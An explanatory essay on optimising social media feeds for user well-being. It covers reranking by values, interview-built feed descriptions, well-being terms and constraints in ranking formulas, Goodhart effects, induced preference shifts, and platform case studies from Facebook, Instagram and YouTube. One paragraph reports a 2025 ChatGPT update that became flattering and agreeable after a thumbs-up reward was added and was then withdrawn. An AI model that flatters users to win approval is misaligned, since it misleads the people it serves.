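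GPT-4o rates posts about as well as a person does. Its ratings differed from the average judgement of several human raters by 0.95 points on average, while individual raters differed by 1.07. However, a post gets a 0 for tolerance whether it attacks tolerance or has nothing to do with it, so a user who dislikes intolerant posts can't use that slider to rank them below unrelated ones.

In the first experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one from X and one ranked by a value they had rated highly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. In the second experiment, participants set the weights themselves with sliders and later tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. They succeeded in 63.4 percent of trials overall.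 People who had moved one slider did better (72.6 percent) than people who had moved several (61.5 percent).

People can therefore notice the difference, although they often miss it when several values are involved. The experiments did not test whether people preferred the result. Each lasted a single session, so they also couldn't show whether people would keep using such a feed or feel better for it. Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings correlated at 0.39 on average with their answers to the values questionnaire, which is some evidence that the settings expressed more than a passing whim. These people's original feeds expressed pleasure and novelty most strongly. Reranking increased values concerned with other people's welfare more than those concerned with status and success.

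Chan and colleagues cite a larger set of classifiers, built by Kolluri and others, that lets people rerank their feeds in real time by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Such scores are useful when well-being is defined as something clicks can't measure, such as personal growth or a healthy community. But they describe the post, not its effect on the reader. The X system rates a post's content without considering who wrote it, so news of a sister's promotion gets the same score for achievement as news of a stranger's, even if the reader is delighted for their sister but would feel like a failure reading about the stranger.

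### Feeds described in plain language

A user could tell the system what they want instead of setting 19 sliders. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. They argue that the main obstacle is now what they call an articulation gap. People ask for "funny posts" without thinking to say how much sarcasm they will tolerate, or ask for news without saying whether they want opinion.

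In their solution, a language model conducts an interview. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then which qualities make a post useful or unwelcome, suggesting examples and difficult cases along the way. The interview produces a written description that a separate step uses to judge and rank real posts.

All 400 participants first wrote a description unaided and were then randomly assigned either to the interview or to revising the description with similar written instructions. After the interview, 48 percent preferred the new feed to the one from their first attempt, 23 percent were neutral and 29 percent preferred the old one. Among those who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly, so the gain seems to come from the interview questions and not just from a second try.

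The study compared two custom feeds, so it doesn't show that people prefer either to an ordinary engagement-based feed. It also doesn't show how many users would complete an interview outside a study. Workshop participants had doubted that people who rarely tap a button would write whole sentences.

*PILOT* (2025) gives the language model a smaller role. Two of the three control panels it compares let users type what they want more or less of. The model turns the request into rules, which take effect only if the user accepts them, and never scores posts. This makes the feed easier to inspect, but rules about words and topics are probably worse than a model's scores at capturing something like gentle humour.

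If well-being means what people want after reflection, written instructions come closest to capturing it, especially if an interview prompts that reflection. Someone can ask for "nothing that makes me compare my body with other people's", which they couldn't express with a like button. The system still has to infer which posts would cause that comparison for that person, and people can only ask it to avoid harms they already know about.

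### Effects that build up over many posts

All of these scores rate posts one at a time, a limitation that better models won't remove on their own. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their survey doesn't measure the session or the sequence of recommendations around each video.

Suppose the first clip of an evening is worth 9 points to a viewer, and each further clip is worth one point less than the one before. The tenth is then worth 0 and the thirteenth −3, so the viewer gains 45 points in total from watching ten clips but only 39 from watching thirteen. If the platform surveys random clips from evenings of thirteen, the average answer is 3 points. A model that has data only about the viewer and the clip will also predict 3 for a fourteenth clip, although that clip would be worth −4.

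Engineers can fix this error by giving the model the number of clips the person has already watched. It can then learn that answers get worse as the evening goes on, provided viewers notice the decline and report it.

Slow harm is harder to detect because no single answer reflects it. If each weight-loss video lowered a vulnerable viewer's satisfaction with their body by 0.002 SD, and these effects added up, a hundred videos would lower it by 0.2 SD. That is a substantial effect, yet the viewer might rate every video as interesting and worth their time. An experiment to detect the effect of one video would need almost 4 million people in each group. Dislikes and plain-language requests would not help either if the viewer never connects the videos with how they feel.

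A platform can instead limit how much of a given kind of content each user sees. Cunningham and colleagues describe research on YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 percent of users most exposed to it, not just the average across users. This approach treats the fortieth diet video differently from the first, but someone has to decide in advance which content is unhealthy in large amounts.

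The other option is to ask about a longer stretch of use. One platform at the workshop recommended questions about a whole session as a middle ground between rating a post and rating one's life, and Bakhshi and colleagues suggest optimising for the answers directly. A session may contain thirty videos and produce only one rating, so the platform would need many sessions to work out which videos, or combinations of them, affected the rating.

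## Putting well-being into the ranking objective

Ratings of posts or sessions affect the feed only once a platform decides how much weight to give them relative to engagement. The platform can add the ratings to its ranking formula or set a minimum rating that the feed has to meet. It can also skip ratings of individual posts and instead adjust the formula until the results of surveys taken months later improve, or train a system to plan whole sequences of posts.

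### A new term in the value model

The simplest method adds one prediction to the weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ + v × s

Here s is the predicted probability that this viewer would call the post worth their time, and v is the weight the platform gives to that answer. In the earlier example, the quarrel (post A) scored 0.65 and the guide (post B) scored 0.40. Suppose a model trained on survey answers predicts an s of 0.30 for the quarrel and 0.70 for the guide. The guide then ranks first if

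0.40 + 0.70v > 0.65 + 0.30v

which means that v has to exceed 0.25/0.40 = 0.625.

Now suppose the model is weak, perhaps because few people answered the survey. Its predictions stay close to the average, at 0.46 for the quarrel and 0.54 for the guide. The gap is only 0.08, so v must exceed 0.25/0.08 = 3.125.

| | Engagement only | Good model, v = 1 | Weak model, v = 1 | Weak model, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
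| Post A, the quarrel | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 2.49 |
| Post B, the guide | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 2.56 |

A company could therefore announce that it now ranks by whether posts are worth people's time, give the new term a weight of 1, and show almost the same feed as before. A larger weight could fix this, but putting the guide first loses 0.25 points of engagement per view, or 25 points per 100 views. In return, the company can expect 40 more satisfied viewers with the good model, losing 0.625 points for each, but only 8 with the weak model, losing 3.125 points for each. If it thinks a satisfied viewer is worth 1 point, it should put the guide first only when it has the good model.

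A larger weight also magnifies the model's mistakes. If the model overrates polished videos by 0.05, they gain 0.05 points at a weight of 1 and 0.20 points at a weight of 4, which is nearly the whole engagement gap between the quarrel and the guide. If a platform's proxy is noisy, collecting more survey answers will probably help more than raising the weight.

### A minimum level of benefit

Instead of setting a price for satisfaction, a platform can decide how much of it to require:

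maximise average engagement, subject to average s ≥ c

Suppose the company wants the top post to have an average s of at least 0.60, and all its viewers are like the one in the example. If a share x of them see the guide first, the good model's predictions average 0.30(1 − x) + 0.70x, so x must be at least 0.75. At x = 0.75, average engagement falls from 0.65 to about 0.46. With the weak model, no mixture of the two posts has a predicted average above 0.54, so the company learns at once that it can't show it has met its target, which it might never notice if it used an added term instead.

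The two methods are closely related, because engineers often enforce a minimum by adding λ(s − c) to the objective and raising λ until the feed meets the minimum. In this example λ ends up at 0.625, the value at which the two posts tie. But the methods give different results when circumstances change. If quarrels become more engaging, a feed with a fixed weight shows more of them, while a feed with a fixed minimum still excludes them and loses more engagement.

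A platform can also reduce harm while keeping relevance above a set minimum. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (*Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, 2023) treated YouTube videos and the recommendations between them as a network. Their algorithm halved exposure to harmful content by replacing 100 of several hundred thousand recommendations, and the new recommendations were at most 5 percent less relevant than the old ones. The result comes from a model of the network, so it doesn't show how real viewers would respond.

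Setting a minimum for the predictions also does not guarantee that users' actual experience meets it, because the predictions may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines a ranking policy π as safe if its true performance ρ(π) is at least a chosen minimum ρ₋ with confidence 1 − δ, and selects the best safe policy. Suppose performance is the share of satisfied viewers, the minimum is 0.60 and the required confidence is 95 percent. A policy with an estimated share of 0.62 and a standard error of 0.02 fails, because its lower confidence bound is about 0.587. With four times as many answers, the standard error would be 0.01 and the lower bound about 0.604, so the same policy would pass.

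*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) applies a related idea after the ranker has run. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates a model's scores on past data, to keep expected exposure to unwanted recommendations below a limit. The guarantee doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution, but it holds only on average, so some users may still see far more unwanted posts than the limit.

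### Tuning the weights to a survey months later

A platform can't add life satisfaction to the formula or set a minimum for it post by post, but it can use it to choose the existing weights:

choose the weights w that maximise Y(w)

Y(w) is the average survey answer among users who have had a feed with weights w for, say, six months. In the example, cutting the weight on comments from 10 to 3 puts the guide first. If users whose feeds have the lower weight later report better lives, the company can adopt it without predicting anyone's satisfaction with a post.

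Stray and colleagues suggest doing this with Bayesian optimisation, the kind of automated search that Instagram's engineers use to tune their weights. People still have to decide whether a change is an improvement when users view more items but spend less time and report lower satisfaction. Stray and colleagues also describe a less demanding method for Twitter, which treated the rare "see less often" tap as the standard of negative value. It then used a statistical model of how actions depend on one another (a user has to view a tweet before sharing it, for instance) to infer the value of more common actions.

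Using surveys to search for better ranking settings is slow and expensive. With 6,300 people per setting, enough to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, testing ten settings takes 63,000 survey responses. Stray and colleagues note that users may need three to six months to adapt fully to a new recommender, so a company could run only a few rounds of tests a year.

A surrogate index shortens the wait by predicting the later survey answer from signals that are available early. It takes three steps:

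1. Analysts find past users for whom the company has both the early signals and the later answer.
2. They fit a formula that predicts the answer, such as Ŷ = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where the x's are early signals.
3. They run a new experiment for a week or two, calculate Ŷ for everyone in it, and compare the groups.

Suppose the fitted formula for satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 is 6 + 2 × (share of sampled posts worth the user's time) − 0.3 × (hours of use after midnight per week). If a new ranking raises the share from 0.50 to 0.55 and adds 0.2 hours of late-night use per week, predicted satisfaction rises by 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 points.

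This prediction holds only if the new ranking affects later satisfaction entirely through those two signals, and if the signals relate to satisfaction as they did before. If the ranking also makes people envy their friends, the index won't capture that effect. The past relationship may not be causal either. Unhappy people may sleep badly and therefore scroll at night, in which case the index would overstate the benefit of getting them off the app at midnight. Early signals can also suggest the opposite of the long-term effect, as activity after one month did in Facebook's holdout. A company that relies on a surrogate index should therefore keep some long experiments running to check it.

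### Planning whole sequences

Stray and colleagues call most deployed recommenders "myopic", because they rank posts by the user's predicted immediate response. Reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions pay off over time, can take later effects into account. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward from the first recommendation, r₂ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

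Suppose a late-night clip is worth 5 points to a viewer tonight but leaves them tired, and tomorrow's session is worth only 2. A short guide is worth 4 tonight, and tomorrow's session is worth 6. A myopic ranker, which counts only tonight's value, picks the clip. If tomorrow's value is discounted by γ = 0.9, the clip is worth 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 and the guide 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, so a ranker that plans ahead picks the guide. Planning ahead could help with harms that build up over an evening or a month, which ratings of single posts miss.

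The calculation depends on having a reward to add up after each recommendation. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun et al., 2022) explains why even long-term engagement is hard to turn into such a reward. If someone starts visiting more often, nobody can tell which video caused it. Rewarding the system only when a long-term change appears gives it too little to learn from, but rewarding it for immediate signals pulls it away from the long-term goal.

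They get around this by comparing histories. A person, or a program with fixed criteria, looks at two sequences of user behaviour and says which is better. The system then learns rewards for single steps that would explain these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two sequences, the assumed probability that the judge prefers the second is

exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If one history totals 1 and the other totals 2, the judge would prefer the second about 73 percent of the time. The same general approach helped to train ChatGPT. But *PrefRec* treats the history with more frequent visits and more watching as the better one, so the published method optimizes for longer-term engagement. To adapt it for well-being, designers could ask people which of two past weeks on the app they would rather repeat.

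Most other uses of reinforcement learning in recommenders have also aimed at engagement. For their student communities, Ognibene and colleagues instead propose maximizing the long-term total of a collective well-being measure. Any such system faces technical obstacles. Engineers usually train it on data from an older recommender, to which users may have reacted differently. It has to choose among a huge number of items, and people's response to each item depends on what else is on the screen. It would also need to estimate states such as boredom or fatigue, which are hard to infer from behaviour.

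### Protecting the most exposed users

A feed can improve on average while doing nothing for the people it harms most. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 users get a feed with 2 percent unhealthy content, and the other 50 get one with 40 percent. The company can afford one of two changes:

| | 950 typical users | 50 most exposed users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Change X | 1% | 40% | 2.95% |
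| Change Y | 2% | 25% | 3.15% |

A team that minimises the average picks change X. A team that minimises exposure among the worst-affected 5 percent picks change Y. The second goal is the one in the research on YouTube's recommender that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Its measure comes from finance, where it is known as conditional value at risk. One way to write the objective is

maximise average reward − λ × (average exposure among the most exposed 5 percent)

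Stray and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Singh and others. It takes the viewing histories with the highest proportions of unhealthy content and penalises the recommender for the average proportion among them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same work as optimising positive feedback while limiting cumulative exposure to health risks. The method reduced the proportion of unhealthy items for the worst-affected users and on average.

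That result concerns exposure, so it doesn't show that the protection leaves engagement intact. In an experiment on recommending advertisements, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) found that algorithms designed to improve the worst outcomes received fewer clicks on average. A company should expect a similar loss of engagement.

The worst-affected group will also include people who don't need protecting. A dietitian who watches weight-loss videos for work looks much like a patient who can't stop watching them. An option to lift the limit would help the dietitian, but the patient could use it too.

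### Stray's slower loop

A platform doesn't have to translate well-being into code straight away. Stray treats the company itself as part of the system that optimises, because managers pursue targets just as algorithms do. He proposes a loop that people run:

1. The company identifies the community it wants to benefit and involves its members.
2. Together they choose an indicator, possibly from an existing well-being framework.
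3. Managers make the indicator a performance measure for the team that runs the product.
4. The team changes the product. It may add a term to the ranking formula, or do something else entirely, such as offering a chronological feed.
5. The company surveys people again and adjusts the product, the indicator or both.

Stray wants the company to be open about each step, so that the community can take part and hold it to account.

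In Facebook's 2018 change, which partly followed this pattern, a survey measure became a team's goal and then a prediction in the ranking formula. Stray points out that the effects on well-being itself occurred outside Facebook, where the company couldn't observe them. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* describes a university that tried a well-being feedback loop during the COVID-19 pandemic. It suggests that social media platforms could use a similar approach, but a university has a much clearer idea of who its community is than a platform does.

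The slower loop can use indicators that no ranking formula could handle, such as loneliness or trust between neighbours. It also lets the team fix problems unrelated to ranking, such as notifications at night. But it works only if managers will wait for the results. KGI's *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), a report by an expert group, notes that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies for delivering large audiences to advertisers. A team whose bonus depends on the number of sessions this quarter is unlikely to accept fewer sessions in exchange for better survey results next year.

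### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Every method so far relies on a proxy, and proxies tend to get worse once people optimise them, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose each post's score is its true benefit plus an error, and the two vary equally. A post that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better than average, because high-scoring posts tend to have errors that raised their scores. This gap between score and benefit grows as the platform selects more strongly for high scores. Engineers can correct for this by pulling extreme scores towards the average.

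They can't correct in the same way for people who change their behaviour. If "worth your time" answers start to determine who gets seen, some creators will make better videos, but others will end each video by telling viewers how much time it saved them. Stray thinks the problem is especially serious on large platforms, where many people seek exposure for financial or political gain. Measures can be designed to be harder to game, but he thinks it is more robust to keep monitoring and changing the measures in use.

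Constantly changing the well-being measure makes it harder to tell whether users are better off than they were three years ago. A sensible compromise is to keep at least one survey out of the ranking system and repeat it in the same words every year. If the well-being score in the ranking formula keeps rising while this survey's results stay flat, the score has probably stopped tracking well-being.

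In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot noticeably more flattering and more willing to agree with whatever users said, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Early tests with users had looked positive. A social media platform that trains its ranker on approval of single posts runs a similar risk.

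### Making users easier to satisfy

A recommender can raise satisfaction by finding better posts for a user or by changing what the user wants. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that systems trained for long-term engagement have an incentive to change what users want. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, because there is more content for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system that plans ahead can therefore score well by moving users towards those tastes, even if nobody intended it to.

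Replacing clicks with satisfaction ratings would not remove the incentive, because a user who has come to expect very little may rate almost anything as worth their time.

Carroll and colleagues propose testing a recommender for this before its release. They train a model on past behaviour to estimate how users' preferences develop, then simulate what the new recommender would do to them. They compare the result with "safe shifts", changes in preference that they have some reason to trust. Their main candidate is the way preferences would develop if the feed were random, as an approximation to having no recommender. The distance between the two is

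D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user chooses at time t, uₜ describes the user's preferences under the new recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ describes what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. Each product gives the value of the item to someone with those preferences. If a viewer now values quarrels at 0.8 but would have valued them at 0.3 after a random feed, each quarrel they choose adds 0.5 to D. A guide that they value at 0.6 instead of 0.5 adds only 0.1. Designers can flag recommenders with a large D or subtract a penalty for it during training.

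In the researchers' simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic recommender, which does not plan ahead, did so less strongly, so removing planning does not fully solve the problem. By the proposed measure, the reinforcement learning recommender did 35 percent worse than the myopic one, which did 40 percent worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still produced engagement.

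The users in these experiments were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how far such unwanted shifts occur in practice. Stray and colleagues report that several other simulations, built in different ways, also produced polarising shifts. They also cite an experiment at Twitter in which the recommender reduced people's consumption of more politically extreme material compared with a chronological feed. That experiment measured what people saw rather than what they had come to want, but it is a good reason not to assume that the simulations describe existing platforms.

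The random feed is also a questionable standard. Someone who discovers a lifelong love of jazz through a recommender ends up with very different tastes from those they would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will penalise some harmless changes. The measure seems more useful as a prompt for further investigation than as a definition of manipulation.

### Rankers that relearn from altered behaviour

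After a company adds a well-being term, the ranker keeps learning from user behaviour, which the new term has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which this continued learning may have reversed the intended effect. The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which had asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

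The company randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to a version of the ranking formula with an extra term:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The bonus b applied only to the reminder videos, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one. It made a reminder more likely but didn't guarantee one. About 18.5 percent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group.

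Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, but late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Their explanation is that the ranker had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed these users such videos, so it had little chance to discover its mistake. The reminders forced it to try, users responded, and the ranker updated its picture of what they liked. Several findings fit this account:

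- The mix of recommended videos changed and stayed changed. The share of games rose by 3.9 percent during the campaign and that of anime by 2.2 percent, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4 percent.
- Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most.
- The share of celebrity videos rose most among users who had previously received a moderate number of them, for whom the ranker plausibly had the most left to learn.
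- Viewing of live streams, which this ranker didn't control, stayed the same.

The experiment provides good evidence that the campaign increased use, because it assigned users to groups at random. The evidence that the ranker's learning caused the increase is weaker, because the researchers inferred this from patterns in the data and did not compare a ranker that learned from the reminders with one that didn't. Users also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended in almost all categories. The researchers attribute this to better matching within categories, but they can't rule out entirely that the celebrities made people feel closer to the platform. The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The researchers estimate that receiving a reminder raised late-night use by 93 percent, although the bonus could add at most one video to a feed of about 400 a day. Another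 platform should try to replicate the result before anyone relies on the exact figures.

Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being. More use at 3 a.m. is a bad sign for a campaign about sleep, but some users may have found videos they liked better. The researchers suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to discover users' hidden preferences, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of protecting users.

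A platform that wants the protection without the extra engagement could exclude responses to its well-being interventions from the ranker's training data, at least until it has checked their effects. It could test this with three randomly assigned groups: one without the intervention, one whose responses are used to train the ranker, and one whose responses are left out. Surveying all three about their sleep some months later would show whether the reminders helped and how much training on the responses changed the result.

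## What platforms found when they aimed at well-being

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long argued that his company doesn't have to choose between its users' well-being and its own interests. In February 2026 he testified in a Los Angeles trial over claims that Instagram's design addicts children. He called it a misconception that Meta does better the more attention it captures, and asked why people would stay if they weren't having a good experience (WSKG, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). If he is right, a platform that improves well-being may lose some engagement at first but will gain in the long run.

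Four changes at large platforms help test this claim. The companies published little about the results, so most of the evidence comes from court cases or from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021.

| Change | Source of the evidence | Early effect on the business | Later effect on the business | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranks for "meaningful social interactions" | Company statements, leaked documents | More daily users | No longer raised sessions by early 2019 | No difference in general well-being |
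| Instagram hides like counts | Leaked documents, court record | Revenue down 1 percent | Unknown | Less negative comparison, no change in general well-being |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | A YouTube executive, quoted in a book | Watch time down 0.5 percent after three weeks | Watch time up after three months | Not reported |
| Facebook removes some quality rules for a test group | A leaked document, a later book | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years | Not reported |

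Leaked documents and court exhibits are not a random sample of a company's research, since the people who release them are usually trying to support an argument. In notes on one leaked Instagram presentation about teenagers, Facebook objected that the survey sample was not random and that the methods could not establish causes. That objection applies less to the results in the table, which come from comparisons with control groups.

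### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but thought the change would be good for the business in the long term.

Facebook had described the research behind the change a month earlier. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), in *Hard Questions*, a post on the company's website, distinguished passive scrolling from active contact with friends. They cited an experiment in which students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in social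 support, depression and loneliness. The study also found that one-to-one contact mattered, especially with close friends, and that broadcasting status updates wasn't enough. It is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, because people may talk to their friends more when they already feel better.

The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from the leaked documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually leave. Zuckerberg said that time spent interacting with people in the feed was more profitable than time spent passively, according to WGBH (2018).

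Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on the same leak, reports that a team had little more than a month to choose the weights. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments to estimate how many more original posts people would write if they received more likes or comments, so part of the formula served to make people post more, whether or not posting made them better off.

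A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, meaning one with at least about five different words, earned 30. The company multiplied these points by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Ten short insults from strangers could therefore earn 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, the same as 90 likes before any adjustment for closeness. The research that Ginsberg and Burke cited gave no reason to expect such exchanges to benefit anyone.

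The change helped the business at first. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, while time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Time spent viewing the News Feed rose, according to a 2019 note quoted by Metz, but the two documents may use different measures. The gains did not extend to every country. In India the change reduced daily users on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed in more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions.

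The results for users were much weaker. The survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout. It was large enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.02 SD if the groups were equal, or 0.04 SD if the holdout had only 5,000 people. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a holdback test in which the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. If that is a relative change, and 20 percent of users had been in the top category, the new figure would be 20.1 percent.

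Other surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. These surveys had no control group, so the answers may also have reflected reactions to the news, including the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal that Facebook was dealing with at the time. The holdout is therefore better evidence of how the ranking itself affected individual users.

Facebook's new ranking may also have changed what publishers and political parties posted. In an email to Facebook in late 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that the ranking rewarded BuzzFeed's most divisive material. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising the publisher or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Facebook's researchers then found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and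 that the same was true at 13 other popular publishers and sites. According to another internal report, the team running one Polish party's social media estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative.

BuzzFeed and the parties had reasons to blame Facebook, and neither the email nor the interviews can show how much of the anger MSI caused. But both are consistent with the company's own analysis, which found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. If publishers did write angrier posts, people in the holdout could see them too, so comparing the two groups would miss some of the harm.

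Employees proposed several fixes to protect users, including removing a boost for posts that people were likely to pass on through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for well-being about two years earlier.

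Facebook also lowered the weight of the angry reaction, first to 1.5 points and then, in a revision planned for October 2020, to zero. According to a proposal quoted by Metz, its authors had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded to the leaks by saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that many of them had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the company had a team to limit the damage. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, tacitly admitting that they were bad measures of meaningful interaction, at least for politics.

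### Instagram's hidden like counts

In 2019, Instagram tested a narrower change, called Project Daisy, which hid the like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. The company hoped to reduce anxiety and comparison among teenagers, and leaked documents show that it also hoped to improve its reputation.

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a working paper from Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab and Shorenstein Center, reproduces many of the leaked results. These are average answers from younger users in the seventh week, with about 2,700 people in each group:

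| Question about the past week | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

The drop in comparing likes is roughly 0.14 SD, which is large for a design change. People's feelings about their feeds barely changed, although the groups were only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.08 SD or more. Among older users, those with hidden counts felt slightly worse about their feeds in the third week, but this difference had mostly gone by the seventh. These results fit Instagram's separate finding that negative comparison fell by 2 percent and general well-being did not change.

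The commercial losses were small but clear. Revenue fell by 1.0 percent, with a margin of error of 0.9, while comments fell by 2.1 percent and sessions by 0.28 percent. Instagram has released a new ranking term for a 0.066 percent gain in sessions, so a product team would find it hard to accept a loss four times that size.

The researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature in March 2020, citing enthusiasm among policy makers, journalists and academics, but called it a judgment call. A later document also discussed blocking the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets. Instagram released it in May 2021 as an option that was off by default, explaining that hidden counts were "beneficial for some, and annoying to others".

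Hiding the counts by default reached almost 50 times as many people as offering an opt-in did (35 percent versus 0.72 percent). Both figures come from an internal document quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts.

The same figures also support Instagram's explanation. If 35 percent left the counts hidden, about 65 percent turned them back on, which is remarkable given how rarely people change settings. The Wire reports from another leaked study that most of the people Facebook interviewed in India firmly opposed removing like counts. Hidden counts also made it harder to find popular posts, which some users wanted to do. A company could reasonably conclude from all this that most adults prefer visible counts. It is a weaker argument for teenagers, who were the reason for the project, and whose comparisons depend partly on what everyone else can see. (Meta's proposed settlement with US states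 in August 2026 would ban like counts on minors' posts, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).)

Facebook tested the same idea in Australia and dropped it. The Harvard paper criticises this decision on the grounds that the results for teenagers were comparable on the two services, but the results in its appendix are less clear. Younger Facebook users with hidden counts worried less about being judged, but they compared their likes with other people's as often as before and were less likely than the control group to think the change would improve Facebook for them.

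### Losses that reversed

The best support for Zuckerberg's claim comes from changes that improved content in a more ordinary sense. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that a classifier labelled "trashy" or "tabloid-style". After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 percent, and a company that decided on that evidence would have cancelled the change. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. This is the company's own success story, told by YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow in a book by the investor John Doerr. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite it, give no sample size or margin of error.

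Facebook saw the same pattern in reverse in the holdout described earlier. Users in the holdout, who were subject to fewer quality rules, were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years. The rules with the largest effect were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. The early result comes from a leaked document and the later one from a 2023 book by Horwitz. These results don't show when the effect reversed.

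A plausible explanation is that people click on such material out of curiosity and only gradually learn that the feed is wasting their time. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they dislike them. Staff at other platforms have had similar experiences. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that many quality scores increase long-term retention. Several platforms said the same of at least one model that predicts survey answers, but not of every such model.

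### What the court cases added

Documents and testimony from lawsuits against Meta in 2025 and 2026 concern the design of its apps more than their ranking formulas. In a 2020 experiment called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to filings by US school districts that Reuters (2025) describes, these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta ended the research instead of publishing it. According to TechSpot, the company had questioned the study's validity and attributed the result to negative press about social media. Participants' expectations could well have affected their answers, but Meta should have responded by running a better study instead of stopping.

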